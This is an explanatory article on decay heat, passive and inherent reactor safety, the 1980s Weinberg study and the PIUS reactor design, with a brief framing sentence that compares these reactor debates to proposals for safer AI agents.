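# The inherently safe reactors of the 1980s, the passive cooling of the AP1000, and what they suggest about AI agents

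## Decay heat, and what active, passive and inherent safety mean

Inherently safe reactors were nuclear power plant designs that engineers in Sweden, Germany and the United States proposed in the 1980s, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They were meant to stay safe through physical principles, such as gravity and the ability of a small core to shed its own heat, rather than through the pumps, emergency generators and trained operators that existing plants relied on. The best known were PIUS, a Swedish reactor immersed in a pool of borated water; the MHTGR, a small gas-cooled reactor; and PRISM, a small sodium-cooled one. Nobody built any of them in that period. Companies that already sold water-cooled reactors instead added gravity-fed and self-circulating cooling to their own designs. One of these, the Westinghouse AP1000, now runs in China and the United States. A similar choice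 has come up in artificial intelligence, where some researchers propose replacing AI agents (systems that pursue goals by taking actions over many steps) with systems that only explain and predict, while developers add safeguards to the agents they already have.

All of these reactor designs respond to the fact that a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down.

### Heat after shutdown

In a reactor, fission occurs when a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom and splits it into two lighter nuclei. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy and two or three neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. When each fission leads on average to exactly one more, the chain reaction holds steady. Newly released neutrons move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. A light-water reactor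 (LWR) uses ordinary water as both moderator and coolant. In a boiling-water reactor (BWR), the steam for the turbine forms in the core. In a pressurized-water reactor (PWR), high pressure keeps the core's water liquid, and the steam forms in separate steam generators. *The Second Nuclear Era* (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, 1984), a study from the Institute for Energy Analysis in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, counted 212 LWRs among the 277 power reactors then operating worldwide.

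Operators or automatic systems stop the chain reaction by dropping neutron-absorbing control rods into the core, an emergency shutdown called a scram. Losing the water also stops the reaction, because the water is the moderator. Fission then dies away over a minute or two, because some fragments release their neutrons late. In an example from *Nuclear Safety*, a Brigham Young University lecture for reactor-design students, fission power drops almost at once to about 6 percent of its former level and is below 2 percent after 100 seconds.

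Decay heat remains after the chain reaction stops. Most fission fragments are unstable and keep emitting beta particles and gamma rays for seconds, days or years, and control rods do not affect this decay. According to the US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, about 7 percent of the energy of an average fission is released after the instant of fission.

A short calculation gives its size. At *t* seconds after a fission, the fragments release about 1.4 *t*^−1.2 MeV per second in beta particles and 1.26 *t*^−1.2 in gamma rays, or 2.66 *t*^−1.2 together. A reactor that ran at constant power for *T* seconds and shut down *t* seconds ago holds fragments of every age from *t* to *t* + *T*. Integrating over those ages yields 13.3 [*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2] MeV, and dividing by the 200 MeV of the original fission turns this into a fraction of the reactor's former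 power:

P/P₀ = 0.066 [*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2]

Here P is the decay heat and P₀ is the thermal power before shutdown. Engineers usually credit the formula to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, although Argonne National Laboratory noted that neither paper cited as its source appears to contain it. The formula works well enough from about ten seconds to a hundred days after shutdown, and the more detailed calculation in *Energy Release from the Decay of Fission Products* agreed satisfactorily with this rule of thumb.

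Take a large plant that produces 3,400 MW of heat and has run for a year, about 31.5 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, *t*^−0.2 is 0.194 and (*t* + *T*)^−0.2 is 0.032. The difference, times 0.066, is 0.0107, and 1.07 percent of 3,400 MW is about 36 MW. The same steps for other times give:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 134 MW |
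| 1 hour | 1.1% | 36 MW |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 16 MW |
| 3 days | 0.34% | 11 to 12 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4.7 MW |

The heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly. At 16 MW, the rate one day after shutdown, it would boil away about 600 tonnes of water a day, so a plant needs either a great deal of water or a way to transfer the heat to the air, a river or the sea. If it has neither, the fuel eventually melts. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, ceramic fuel pellets retain 98 percent of fission products unless they melt, so reactor safety depends largely on keeping the fuel cool.

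### Why a light-water reactor leaves little time

How long operators have to restore cooling depends on how much material there is to absorb the heat. The LWR has little because its designers first developed it for submarines, where the reactor had to be compact. Weinberg and colleagues put the power density of a large PWR at 100 kW per litre of core. They estimated that if cooling stopped in a 1,000 MW (electrical) PWR, the water temperature would rise by about 30°C a minute even after a scram, and the pressure would also rise rapidly. The heating slows as the decay heat falls, but emergency equipment still has to start within minutes.

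The cores of some early power reactors could survive without cooling. Larger cores could melt through their vessels, because power had grown faster than the surface through which heat could escape. The American Nuclear Society's *Inherent and engineered safety* traces this change to 1966, when the US Atomic Energy Commission was processing applications for much larger plants and had William Ergen lead a task force on them. The commission then ordered plants to fit stronger emergency core cooling by 1974. Indian Point-1 in New York could not comply and shut down permanently that year.

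An emergency core cooling system replaces lost water and keeps it moving past the fuel. In the arrangement BYU describes, low pressure in the reactor or high pressure in the containment building starts high-pressure injection pumps, which can force water in while the reactor is still near its working pressure. If the water level keeps falling, relief valves release steam to lower the pressure so that low-pressure pumps with a larger supply can take over. Sprays cool the containment building. The electricity comes from the grid or, if that fails, from diesel generators, with batteries for the instruments and controls. In a comparison of reactor types, *Developmental Light-Water Reactor Program* (1989), Forsberg, a nuclear engineer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, listed the needs of existing light-water reactors as reliable AC power, pumps, valves and operator action, though the last "not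 immediately".

At Three Mile Island most of this equipment worked. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. Within about ten seconds, pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor scrammed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A lamp in the control room showed only that the command to close had been sent, so the operators believed the valve was shut. Water escaped through it for more than two hours. The high-pressure injection pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water, but the operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer (the tank that controls the system's pressure), concluded that the system was too full, and throttled the flow. The upper part of the core boiled dry. Decay heat, together with heat from the reaction of steam with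 the fuel's zirconium cladding, melted about half of the fuel. The containment building held nearly all of the radioactivity. As Weinberg and colleagues pointed out, very similar events had already occurred at the Oconee, Rancho Seco and Davis-Besse plants, and the operators at Three Mile Island did not know of them.

Engineers express the risk of such an outcome as a core damage frequency, the estimated chance per reactor-year that the fuel suffers serious damage (often called "core-melt probability" in the 1980s). At one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one damaged core a century on average. The estimate comes from probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the chains of failures that end in core damage, assign a probability to each link and combine these into a total. Designers duplicate equipment because two pumps that each fail once in a hundred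 demands fail together only once in ten thousand, provided that the failures are independent. If a single flood or loss of power can disable both pumps, most of that benefit is lost.

Duplicating safety equipment can greatly reduce the calculated probability of a core melt. For the British Sizewell B plant, designers started from a standard American PWR and added, among other things, a second pair of emergency diesels, more injection pumps and a wider separation between the auxiliary feedwater pumps. Weinberg and colleagues reported a calculated core-melt probability about a hundred times lower than that of a typical US reactor, with a capital cost about 20 percent higher. They also judged that changes after Three Mile Island had made American LWRs three to six times less likely to melt than before. These calculations include only the failures that analysts listed, and events like the operators'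 decision at Three Mile Island to cut back a working system are the hardest to list in advance.

### Definitions and grades

In the 1980s vendors and laboratories used "passive" and "inherently safe" freely and in conflicting senses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) convened a meeting on the terms in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988. The resulting IAEA document, *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), required every definition to pass a "sanity test": nobody should be able to use a definition to call Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe based on what people knew before the accidents.

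In these definitions, inherent safety means eliminating a specified hazard through the choice of materials and design concept. A plant with no combustible materials is inherently safe against fire, whatever else happens in an accident. The claim is absolute because it doesn't depend on a device that could fail, and so it applies only to that hazard. For a whole reactor to be inherently safe, it would have to be free of fission products and their decay heat, of any potential for a runaway chain reaction, and of energy releases from high temperature, high pressure or chemical reactions. The IAEA said this appeared impossible at practical sizes and advised against calling any entire plant "inherently safe".

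Where a hazard remains, engineers install something to control it, and "active" and "passive" describe how that something works. Any safety system has to move from its normal state to its protective one. This takes a signal or a change in conditions to set it off, a force to make the change, and a means of carrying on afterwards. If the system supplies all three from within, from gravity, the properties of materials or stored energy, it is passive. If it needs them from outside, it is active. The drafters at first considered "no moving parts" as the dividing line, but that forced them to argue over exceptions such as the check valve, a flap that the pressure of the fluid pushes open in one direction only. Some of them doubted that check valves were reliable enough to count as passive. The group decided that reliability was a separate matter from the principle of operation, settled on "no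 external inputs", and divided passive systems into four grades:

| Grade | Outside signal | Moving parts | Moving fluid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | Fuel cladding; a core that cools by conduction and radiation alone |
| B | No | No | Yes | Water that circulates naturally through a heat exchanger in a pool |
| C | No | Yes | Possibly | A pressurized tank that discharges through a check valve |
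| D | Yes | Yes | Usually | Gravity-fed water behind a battery-powered valve |

In natural circulation, the mechanism in the example for grade B, fluid flows because hot fluid is less dense than cold fluid and rises above it. Grade D is a compromise that the IAEA labelled "passive execution/active initiation". A grade D system must draw its energy from a store, such as a battery or a raised tank, and may have no active components other than instruments, controls and valves. The valves that start the system must work by a single action, and it must not need a person to start it.

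A higher grade does not mean a better system. Passive devices can still crack, corrode or stick, and the IAEA noted that active ones allow much more precise control, which may be desirable when operators are managing an accident. Passive systems do remove two causes of failure, the loss of outside power and the absence of human action. They therefore tend to lengthen the grace period, which is how long the plant stays safe after an accident begins if its staff do nothing. A grace period is meaningful only if the accidents it covers and the limit on radiation dose are stated.

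The IAEA's 2023 *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* still names the 1991 document as the most common reference for classifying passive systems, and still discourages the unqualified term "inherently safe". Its definition of a passive system is looser than the 1991 document's because it allows manual as well as automatic initiation.

### A diesel pump, a draining tank and a small core

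A diesel-driven pump is active even if it has its own fuel tank, because something has to start the engine and the water flows only while the engine runs. Grade D excludes power from continuously running machinery and does not allow pumps among its active components. Adding more pumps of the same kind, as at Sizewell B, makes the system more reliable but does not make it passive.

The grade of a raised tank that drains into the reactor depends on how its valve opens. If a check valve opens by itself when the reactor's pressure drops, the tank belongs to grade C. If instruments must detect the accident and a battery must open the valve, it belongs to grade D. If an operator must open the valve, the 1991 rules do not count the tank as passive at all. Much of the AP1000's emergency cooling consists of such tanks and valves. Forsberg listed the needs of its smaller predecessor, the AP600, as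 batteries and a few small valves, with no pumps or operator action. That is far less than an ordinary LWR needs, but the design still depends on valves moving when they should, and the accident at Three Mile Island became serious when a valve failed to close.

Doubling every dimension of a core at the same power density multiplies its heat by eight but its surface by only four, so each square metre has to pass twice as much heat. If the core is small enough and its power density low enough, decay heat escapes through the walls as fast as it is produced, at a temperature the fuel can withstand, and no valve is needed. If the heat leaves by conduction and radiation alone, the cooling is grade A. If it also depends on air rising past the reactor vessel, the cooling is grade B, and someone has to make sure that the air ducts stay open. The IAEA definition of *inherent* safety is stricter. Such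 a core is inherently safe against overheating only if no change of any kind, including damage to the structures around it, can bring the hazard back. Even then, it would be inherently safe only against overheating. It still contains fission products, and its designers have to deal separately with fire and with a runaway chain reaction.

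## The case for a new kind of reactor after Three Mile Island

American utilities placed their last reactor orders in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. By 1983 they had cancelled 58 reactors they had ordered or begun to build, according to Weinberg and colleagues. Demand for electricity, which had long grown by about 7 percent a year, was now growing by just over 2 percent. Reactors had also become much more expensive. The 57 units that utilities finished before 1981 cost $587 per kilowatt on average, in 1983 dollars, while units due in the 1980s would cost between $1,100 and $3,500 or more.

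The accident deepened a slump in the nuclear industry that had already begun. In an article for the American Nuclear Society, Will Davis counts more than 30 reactor cancellations before the accident and notes that public support had started to slip in the mid-1970s. Afterwards, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped licensing new reactors for a year and drew up a plan of 347 actions on plant design, operation and emergency preparation. Detroit Edison attributed $138 million of the cost of its unfinished Fermi-2 plant to changes that followed the accident.

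### From Lilienthal's book to the Weinberg study

David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, published *Atomic Energy: A New Start* in 1980. He argued that the country must not let nuclear power die, and that reviving it would take reactors whose safety was obvious to the public. Shortly before his death he discussed the idea with staff at the Institute for Energy Analysis in Oak Ridge, who were already thinking along similar lines. In a 1976 study they had concluded that the United States could go 25 years without new reactors and avoid intolerable harm, but that this would put very great pressure on coal. They held workshops in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in 1976 and 1979, mainly on how to improve the institutions that ran and regulated nuclear power. At a third workshop, in Oak Ridge in 1980, a dozen veterans of early reactor development recommended a serious study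 of reactors that were inherently more forgiving than the light-water reactor.

Alvin Weinberg led that study. He had worked on the Manhattan Project and later directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and he bore some responsibility for the success of the LWR. Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, at first preferred sodium as a coolant for submarines, but Weinberg persuaded him to use water, partly because it was simple, according to notes on Weinberg's memoir by the nuclear engineer Nick Touran.

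The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation gave $400,000 for work on reactor technology and $53,000 for work on regulation. Weinberg's group worked from October 1981 to September 1983 and published *The Second Nuclear Era* as a report in 1984 and as a book in 1985.

### The argument of *The Second Nuclear Era*

Weinberg and colleagues did not think existing reactors were dangerous. They judged that most LWRs already met the NRC's proposed safety goal of no more than one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the roughly 500 power reactors they expected worldwide by the end of the century would have one core melt every 20 years on average. But if concern about carbon dioxide or acid rain later pushed the world to build ten times as many, there would be a melt every two years. Even a melt that harmed nobody outside the plant would threaten everyone who had invested in nuclear power. They therefore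 wanted a stricter goal for new reactors, which they thought improved LWRs such as Sizewell B could meet.

All of this rested on probabilistic risk assessment, and the estimates could be wrong. Weinberg's group tested how much an error might matter, using a median core-melt probability of about 1 in 60,000 per reactor-year. If that figure was exact, the expected number of melts in 9,000 reactor-years was 0.14. If it might be ten times too high or too low, the expected number rose to 0.23. The group found this reassuring, since even a very large uncertainty did not quite double the result. But the result still depended on the median being right, and the group's own work gave some reason to doubt that. The best-known assessment, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT for the government and published in 1975, had put the median for PWRs at about one melt per 15,000 reactor-years. Weinberg's group concluded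 that the true probability before Three Mile Island had been perhaps twice the Rasmussen team's estimate.

Most people could not check such calculations and had little reason to trust them. Weinberg's group wrote that regulators in a democracy cannot treat a technology in a way that everyone will consider fair when half the public thinks it is dangerous. They cited polls in which less than half the public favoured expanding nuclear power. But in the 1983 compilation of surveys that Davis cites, a majority favoured both using and expanding nuclear power, even though most people saw no guarantee against a catastrophic accident.

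Engineers could keep lowering the calculated risk by adding equipment, but the equipment had drawbacks besides its price. Protecting a plant against earthquakes took about $150 million worth of pipe supports, engineering and snubbers (devices that restrain pipes during a shock). The snubbers often failed, and the stiffened pipework was harder to inspect and repair. Weinberg's group thought it debatable whether these measures had made plants safer. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organisation, had interviewed 57 managers, operators and maintenance staff at 11 utilities. The interviewees believed their reactors were safe but complained that the NRC kept requiring new safety systems with little coordination. They said this made plants harder to run and might often make them less safe.

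The group then argued for a reactor that relied on simple physical principles to keep its core from melting. Such a plant would need fewer safety systems, so its owner would have less to test and replace. Builders could use ordinary commercial equipment in the rest of the plant, which the German licensing authorities had already accepted for a small gas-cooled design. The reactor would also suit countries with less technical experience or less political stability, since its safety would depend less on the people running it. And because its safety would be easy to understand, the public might accept it.

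The cost argument depends on the group's explicit assumption that fear of the 15 billion curies of radioactivity inside a large reactor was the root of the industry's troubles with regulation, cost and public opinion. Their own figures only partly support this. They attributed most of the rise in construction costs to poor labour productivity, high interest rates and long construction schedules, then argued that safety requirements lay behind many of these problems because they made plants so complicated to build. They also blamed the lack of orders on slow growth in demand, which no reactor design could have changed. In a 1985 summary for the journal *Energy*, Weinberg and colleagues put slow growth first among the causes, ahead of high costs and public opposition.

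### A prototype and lighter regulation

The group made two recommendations. The first, a mild one, was that government and industry could carry on as they were if the country was satisfied with improved light-water reactors. These would endanger the public very little, even if there were several times as many reactors, though their high and uncertain cost might limit sales.

The second was to develop an inherently safe reactor and, if the early work went well, to build a prototype of about 100 MW (electrical). The group preferred PIUS (Process Inherent Ultimately Safe), which would shut itself down by letting in the borated water around it. ASEA-ATOM, the Swedish reactor company, had begun the design in 1979. As a modified PWR, it could use much existing technology, and it seemed unusually resistant to sabotage and acts of war. The group's second choice was the modular high-temperature gas-cooled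 reactor (HTGR), the type that includes the MHTGR, but they doubted that it could withstand a terrorist attack or compete on cost. They called PIUS inherently safe because several dozen experts had looked for a sequence of events that would melt its core and found none. That does not prove that none exists, and the claim is weaker than the IAEA's later definition requires.

They estimated that the prototype would take 10 to 12 years and cost about $500 million, some of which might come from abroad or from private sources. The project would begin with studies to select the best concept. Engineers would then develop the hardware and test the underlying principle. Detailed design, licensing and construction would come last and cost the most. The total is $5,000 per kilowatt, well above the price of the large plants then under construction, but it includes development that later units would not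 repeat. Nobody could yet say what those units would cost, because PIUS was, in the group's words, "still a concept and not even a design".

Any saving depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). "The greater the inherent safety, the smaller is the NRC's role," they wrote. They conceded that inherently safe reactors could compete only if the NRC recognised their safety and relaxed its detailed rules. Building a prototype was partly a way to get that recognition, since it would show whether the NRC could license the design.

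Some reactor vendors were sceptical of PIUS, and a successful demonstration might have hurt sales of their own reactors. The group thought this worry unrealistic while vendors had so little prospect of selling new reactors in the United States. If PIUS proved cheap as well as safe, the vendors could build it themselves, and strong utilities could choose between it and an LWR.

### What the advisers thought

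Three members of the study's advisory committee added signed comments. All three supported building PIUS or something like it, but they disagreed about why it was needed.

Hans Bethe, the Cornell physicist, was more confident in existing reactors than the report was. He thought they might be safe enough even for a world with many more than 500 of them. He still found a "supersafe" reactor highly desirable and suggested paying for it with the money the government had saved by cancelling the Clinch River Breeder Reactor. He thought orders had stopped mainly because new plants cost too much and, above all, because their cost was hard to predict. Standard designs had helped with this in France.

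S. David Freeman, a director of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, thought that the report understated the need. He considered most of the industry out of touch with the public for believing that marginal improvements to existing designs would be good enough. People who had seen the experts fail to predict Three Mile Island would not care whether the next failure was predicted in 10,000 years or 100,000. They assumed that anything that could go wrong would, and he suspected that this assumption was more reliable than the calculations, which did not fully allow for careless operators, bad construction and inattentive managers. Expensive regulation reflected the public's distrust, so he expected regulators to require much less of a reactor that could not melt. He also warned that Washington could not be expected to pay for the research unless the industry recognised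 that its survival depended on it.

H. G. MacPherson, a consultant to the Institute, saw no rational basis for demanding more safety as the number of reactors grew. He read the numbers as showing that the danger from reactor accidents deserved "no more than a few minutes attention". But he recognised that his confidence came from an engineering background that most people lacked. They had to rely on experts, and some of those who opposed nuclear power were at least as qualified as he was. He thought that if the public could not settle that dispute, a transparently much safer reactor might be needed.

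MacPherson also thought that only PIUS qualified, and he considered it fundamentally different from every other proposal. He had begun the study doubting that anyone would find a reactor safe enough to change people's minds. He thought the other designs, including the modular HTGR, were open to easily imagined accidents in which only engineered safeguards would protect the public. He was especially puzzled to see sodium-cooled fast reactors listed as potentially inherently safe, since engineers had long worried about runaway chain reactions in them.

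### Lidsky and the small gas-cooled reactor

Lawrence Lidsky, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, disagreed about which design qualified and wanted small reactors cooled by helium. In The New Republic's *Safe Nuclear Power and the Coalition Against It*, he compared early nuclear power to the early car industry, when steam, diesel and gasoline vehicles competed. He argued that the LWR had won at least as much through politics as through technology, although people knew at the time that it was "an exceedingly complex, unforgiving device". Weinberg's group was kinder to the LWR, saying it was simple and compact in a submarine and became complicated when engineers had to protect the larger cores of power stations. In 1989 Lidsky told The Christian Science Monitor (*Reactor Design Aims for Safety*) that engineers had taken a cheap reactor and tried to make it safe, and he proposed starting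 with a safe one instead.

Harold Agnew, then president of the reactor company General Atomic, had already argued for gas cooling in *Gas-Cooled Nuclear Power Reactors* (Scientific American, June 1981), saying that it made a loss of coolant like the one at Three Mile Island all but impossible. But the large gas-cooled plant that his company was developing still needed emergency cooling. Weinberg's group found that it was about as likely as an LWR to suffer an accident that ruined the plant, though less radioactivity would reach the public. That risk mattered to utilities, because the owners of Three Mile Island had lost their investment even though the accident did little harm to anyone's health. An IAEA article on the American programme lists that loss, public concern and the growing number of safety requirements among the reasons its backers turned to small modules.

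Lidsky used the same distinction to explain away the worst American experience with gas cooling, the 330 MW Fort St. Vrain plant in Colorado, which had broken down repeatedly over its first decade. He blamed the plant's size, which meant it needed a cooling system as complex as a conventional plant's. His own modules would produce about 80 MW each. Factories could mass-produce their main parts, and a utility could combine several modules to make a large plant.

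### Chernobyl and the industry's reply

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Unlike at Three Mile Island, the chain reaction ran out of control. The reactor used graphite as its moderator and water as its coolant, so when the water boiled away, the graphite kept slowing neutrons and the power could rise. An LWR loses its moderator when it loses its water, so Western vendors could fairly say that their reactors would not fail in the same way.

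The accident nevertheless brought inherently safe designs to a much wider audience. In Time's *A Chernobyl-Proof Reactor?*, Lidsky, a consultant on an NRC study, called the modular gas-cooled reactor the only truly disaster-proof design. Alan Crane of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, agreed that it eliminated "the accident of greatest concern". Even Robert Pollard of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who wanted every American nuclear plant shut down, told Time that it was a much better idea than current reactors because it was "a much slower-acting machine".

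MacPherson thought that only PIUS was safe enough, and Lidsky thought the same of the gas-cooled module. Much of the difference lies in how outside events might damage each reactor. According to Time, PIUS could conceivably melt if an earthquake emptied its pool. Weinberg's group had noted that an earthquake, explosion or attack might break open the gas-cooled reactor and expose its fuel to air, where it could burn. The group thought such events very unlikely, but neither design had eliminated every serious accident.

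Neither was close to sale. Lidsky thought a gas-cooled module could be running in the United States by 1996 with a concentrated effort. According to another article in Time, such designs would probably not be ready for wide use before the turn of the century.

Improved LWRs were much further along. General Electric and Westinghouse were already developing advanced models with Japanese partners, and Weinberg's group accepted that these would be safe enough. Davis writes in his American Nuclear Society article that the industry had also grown wary of anything other than an LWR. The NRC had such a backlog after Three Mile Island that a radically new design could not get a licence within a reasonable time, and demand was so weak that no utility would try to get one. Weinberg had met similar resistance when the government dropped the molten-salt reactor his laboratory had developed. In the memoir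 that Touran annotates, he wrote that the greater hurdle for an unfamiliar technology is to convince influential people who are "intellectually and emotionally attached to a different technology".

A third option, between the two, was a cheap LWR that was simple to operate and relied on a few easily understood features. Weinberg and colleagues listed reliable shutdown, a reliable supply of water to keep the core covered, and a dedicated system for removing decay heat. They were disappointed that nobody in industry or government was sponsoring such a design, and they doubted that the industry would pay for one until the NRC changed its approach to regulation. EPRI later took up much the same idea on behalf of the utilities.

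## PIUS, a reactor immersed in the water that shuts it down

PIUS, the reactor that Weinberg's group wanted built, is a pressurized-water reactor with its core near the bottom of a deep pool. The pool water is cold and contains boron, which absorbs neutrons, so it would stop the chain reaction if it entered the core. Two passages without valves connect the pool to the reactor. While the plant runs, its pumps maintain a pressure balance that keeps the pool water out. If the pumps stop, the water flows in, stops the chain reaction and carries away the decay heat.

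### From city heating to electricity

The principle came from SECURE (Safe and Environmentally Clean Urban Reactor), a smaller reactor that a Finnish-Swedish group developed in 1976 and 1977 to supply a city's district heating network. According to *Core design and dynamics of the secure district heating reactor*, the special safety requirements for such a plant led to an unusual design that needed no active components to shut down. The reactor would run at low temperature and pressure inside a large pool of cold water containing about 1,000 parts per million of boron. On shutdown, the pool water would flow into the reactor. Weinberg and colleagues mentioned a proposal to build one in Helsinki.

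ASEA-ATOM began work on a version for generating electricity in 1979, when Sweden had a moratorium on nuclear power. Forsberg credits the invention to Kåre Hannerz, an engineer at the company. The reactor was meant to survive equipment failures, operator errors, earthquakes and sabotage for at least a week without any human action, and ideally to be able to run again afterwards. *Adapting the LWR to future needs*, an article from the company, added that the design should be easy for a layperson to understand and should use basic technology that had already been demonstrated.

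Generating electricity made the design harder. A turbine needs much higher temperatures than a heating network does, and water stays liquid at those temperatures only under high pressure. The pool was openly connected to the reactor, so the whole pool had to be at high pressure too.

### The vessel and the density locks

In the first design, the pool filled a cavity 13 m wide and about 35 m high inside a vessel of prestressed concrete, which steel tendons hold in compression. The cavity also contained the entire primary circuit, including the core, pumps, steam generators and connecting pipes. A steam space at the top kept both the pool and the circuit at about 90 atmospheres, so the walls between them had to withstand only a small difference in pressure. The circuit needed a layer of insulation, however, because its water was at about 270°C and the pool was at about 50°C.

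The core sat at the base of the riser, a column of hot water about 30 m high. The primary circuit had two openings to the pool, one below the core and one near the top of the riser. Designers called these openings density locks. In each one, hot water stayed on top of cold water because it was less dense. A honeycomb about 1.5 m high in each opening suppressed currents that might mix the two.

### How the pumps keep the pool water out

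Forsberg explains the balance by first describing a reactor without pumps. The core heats the water in the riser, the heavier pool water pushes in from below, and hot water leaves at the top. The flow speeds up until the pressure lost to friction in the core and riser equals the pressure difference between the cold and hot columns. The pool water contains boron, so it would soon shut down the core.

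PIUS adds a pump and a steam generator, which take hot water from the top of the riser, cool it and return it below the core. If the pump moves exactly as much water as would circulate naturally, the pressures on the two sides of each density lock are equal, so nothing flows through the locks and the core gets all its water from the pump. The pump only has to overcome friction in the steam generator and its pipes.

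The pressure difference that drives natural circulation is

Δp = (ρ_cold − ρ_hot) *g* *h*

where ρ is the density of the water, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *h* is the height of the column. At 90 atmospheres, water has a density of about 992 kg/m³ at 50°C and 772 kg/m³ at 270°C. For a 30 m column, 220 × 9.81 × 30 gives about 65,000 pascals, or 0.64 of an atmosphere. Weinberg and colleagues gave "about half an atmosphere", which would correspond to a hot column of 23 or 24 m. Since their temperatures and height were approximate, the two figures agree reasonably well.

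The pump does not have to match the natural flow exactly. If it runs slightly slow, pool water rises a little way into the lower lock. This shortens the hot column and reduces the driving pressure until the forces balance again. But if the boundary in one lock moves the full 1.5 m, the driving pressure changes by only about 5 percent. That corresponds to a 2 or 3 percent change in flow, because friction grows roughly with the square of the flow. Instruments therefore track the boundary, and the control system adjusts the pump speed to keep it in place.

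PIUS has no control rods. Operators set the power range by adjusting the small amount of boron in the reactor's own water, and make faster changes by adjusting the water's temperature. When more feedwater goes to the steam generators, the water returning to the core is colder and denser, so it slows neutrons more effectively and the power rises. The water leaving the core stays at a constant temperature, so the weight of the riser column, on which the pressure balance depends, hardly changes.

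### What happens when a pump fails

Suppose that the pumps lose electricity:

1. Flow through the core slows, and friction there falls.
2. The cold pool now pushes harder than the hot column and the remaining friction can resist. Pool water enters through the lower lock, and hot water leaves through the upper one.
3. Boron reaches the core and stops the chain reaction.
4. Decay heat keeps the water in the riser warmer than the pool, so water continues to circulate from the pool through the core and back.
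5. The pool slowly warms. If its own cooling has failed as well, it eventually boils, and a relief valve at the top of the vessel releases the steam.

In the design that Weinberg's group described, the water would cover the core for a week, after which fire trucks could refill the pool. The decay-heat formula supports the estimate of a week. A later version of PIUS produced 2,000 MW of heat and had about 3,300 m³ of water in its cavity. After a year at full power, its fuel would release about 4.4 million megajoules in the first week after shutdown. At atmospheric pressure, the pool would start to boil after about half a day, and about half the water would have boiled away by the end of the week. The core, near the bottom, would still be under water.

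Other faults upset the balance too. If a pump runs too fast, it sucks pool water in through the upper lock and sends some of it to the core. If the steam generators lose their feedwater or the reactor produces too much power, water in the core starts to boil. Steam makes the riser column much lighter, which strengthens natural circulation. ASEA-ATOM deliberately chose a pump too small to keep up with that flow, so pool water enters from below.

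None of these responses needs a signal, a valve or an operator to begin. By the IAEA's 1991 definitions they fit grade B, in which fluid moves but no mechanical part has to. However, a summary by ABB, the company that ASEA-ATOM became part of, rated the entry of pool water as grade C.

### The boundary between hot and cold water

Reviewers of the first design worried most about whether the boundaries in the density locks would stay stable, especially during sudden changes. In ASEA-ATOM's computer model, the boundaries stayed stable in every severe case the company tried. But Weinberg and colleagues wrote that a surprisingly complex set of factors determined where the boundaries lay. This made the model complicated, and they considered its validity uncertain.

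In 1984 ASEA-ATOM and the Tennessee Valley Authority were both running experiments on the problem. ASEA-ATOM used a large loop in its laboratories, heated by electricity instead of nuclear fuel. The company's paper *The secure heating reactor* reported that the loop had demonstrated the flow of water and its response to disturbances. In its description of PIUS for the IAEA's *Design and development status of small and medium reactor systems 1995* (1996), ABB similarly said that the self-protecting flow had worked in normal operation and in severe transients.

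These tests addressed the right problem, since a heated loop can show whether the boundary holds and whether cold water enters when it should. But the loop used electric heaters, which have no chain reaction for boron to stop, so it tested the movement of the water and not the nuclear shutdown. The positive results also came from the company that hoped to sell the reactor.

A boundary that gives way too easily would be safe but expensive, because every unnecessary shutdown would interrupt power production and operators would have to remove the boron before restarting. ABB's later design replaced the honeycombs with bundles of tubes and added a buffer of hot water above the boundary in each lock. In a minor disturbance, the boundary could move through this buffer without letting pool water reach the core.

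### Moving the steam generators out of the pool

Maintenance was another serious objection, because workers would have had to service the first design's steam generators and pumps through deep water. Weinberg's group pointed out that the primary circuit of an ordinary PWR is also too radioactive for people to work on by hand. They thought special remote tools could make PIUS's maintenance costs comparable to those of a PWR.

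By 1989 ABB had a design that moved this equipment outside the concrete vessel and would produce about 640 MW of electricity. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) listed it among the advanced reactors that vendors had presented to the Council's committee.

| | First design | Later design |
|---|---|---|
| Cavity | 13 m wide, about 35 m high | About 12 m wide, 38 m deep |
| Water in the primary circuit | About 270°C | 260°C entering the core, 290°C leaving it |
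| Steam generators and pumps | Inside the vessel, under water | Outside the vessel |
| Density locks | Honeycombs about 1.5 m high | Tube bundles with a buffer of hot water |
| If powered pool cooling fails | Pool boils and lasts about a week | Air cools the pool; if that fails too, it lasts about a week |

The move made the equipment easier to reach, but large pipes now carried reactor water out of the vessel, and a broken pipe could siphon water out of the pool. ABB added a siphon breaker, an open connection between the return pipe and the steam space at the top of the vessel. If the water level drops far enough, steam enters through this connection and stops the siphoning.

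ABB illustrated this with a complete break in a pipe returning water to the core. Water pours out until its level in the vessel falls below the pipe connections and the pressures inside and outside the vessel equalise. The siphon breaker stops the flow from the return side. Pressure in the containment building peaks at 2.7 times atmospheric pressure after about a minute and falls nearly to normal within about two hours. Meanwhile, pool water circulates through the core. *A cold-leg LOCA in PIUS* (1993), which studies the same kind of break, also describes the pool water entering once the pumps can no longer hold the balance.

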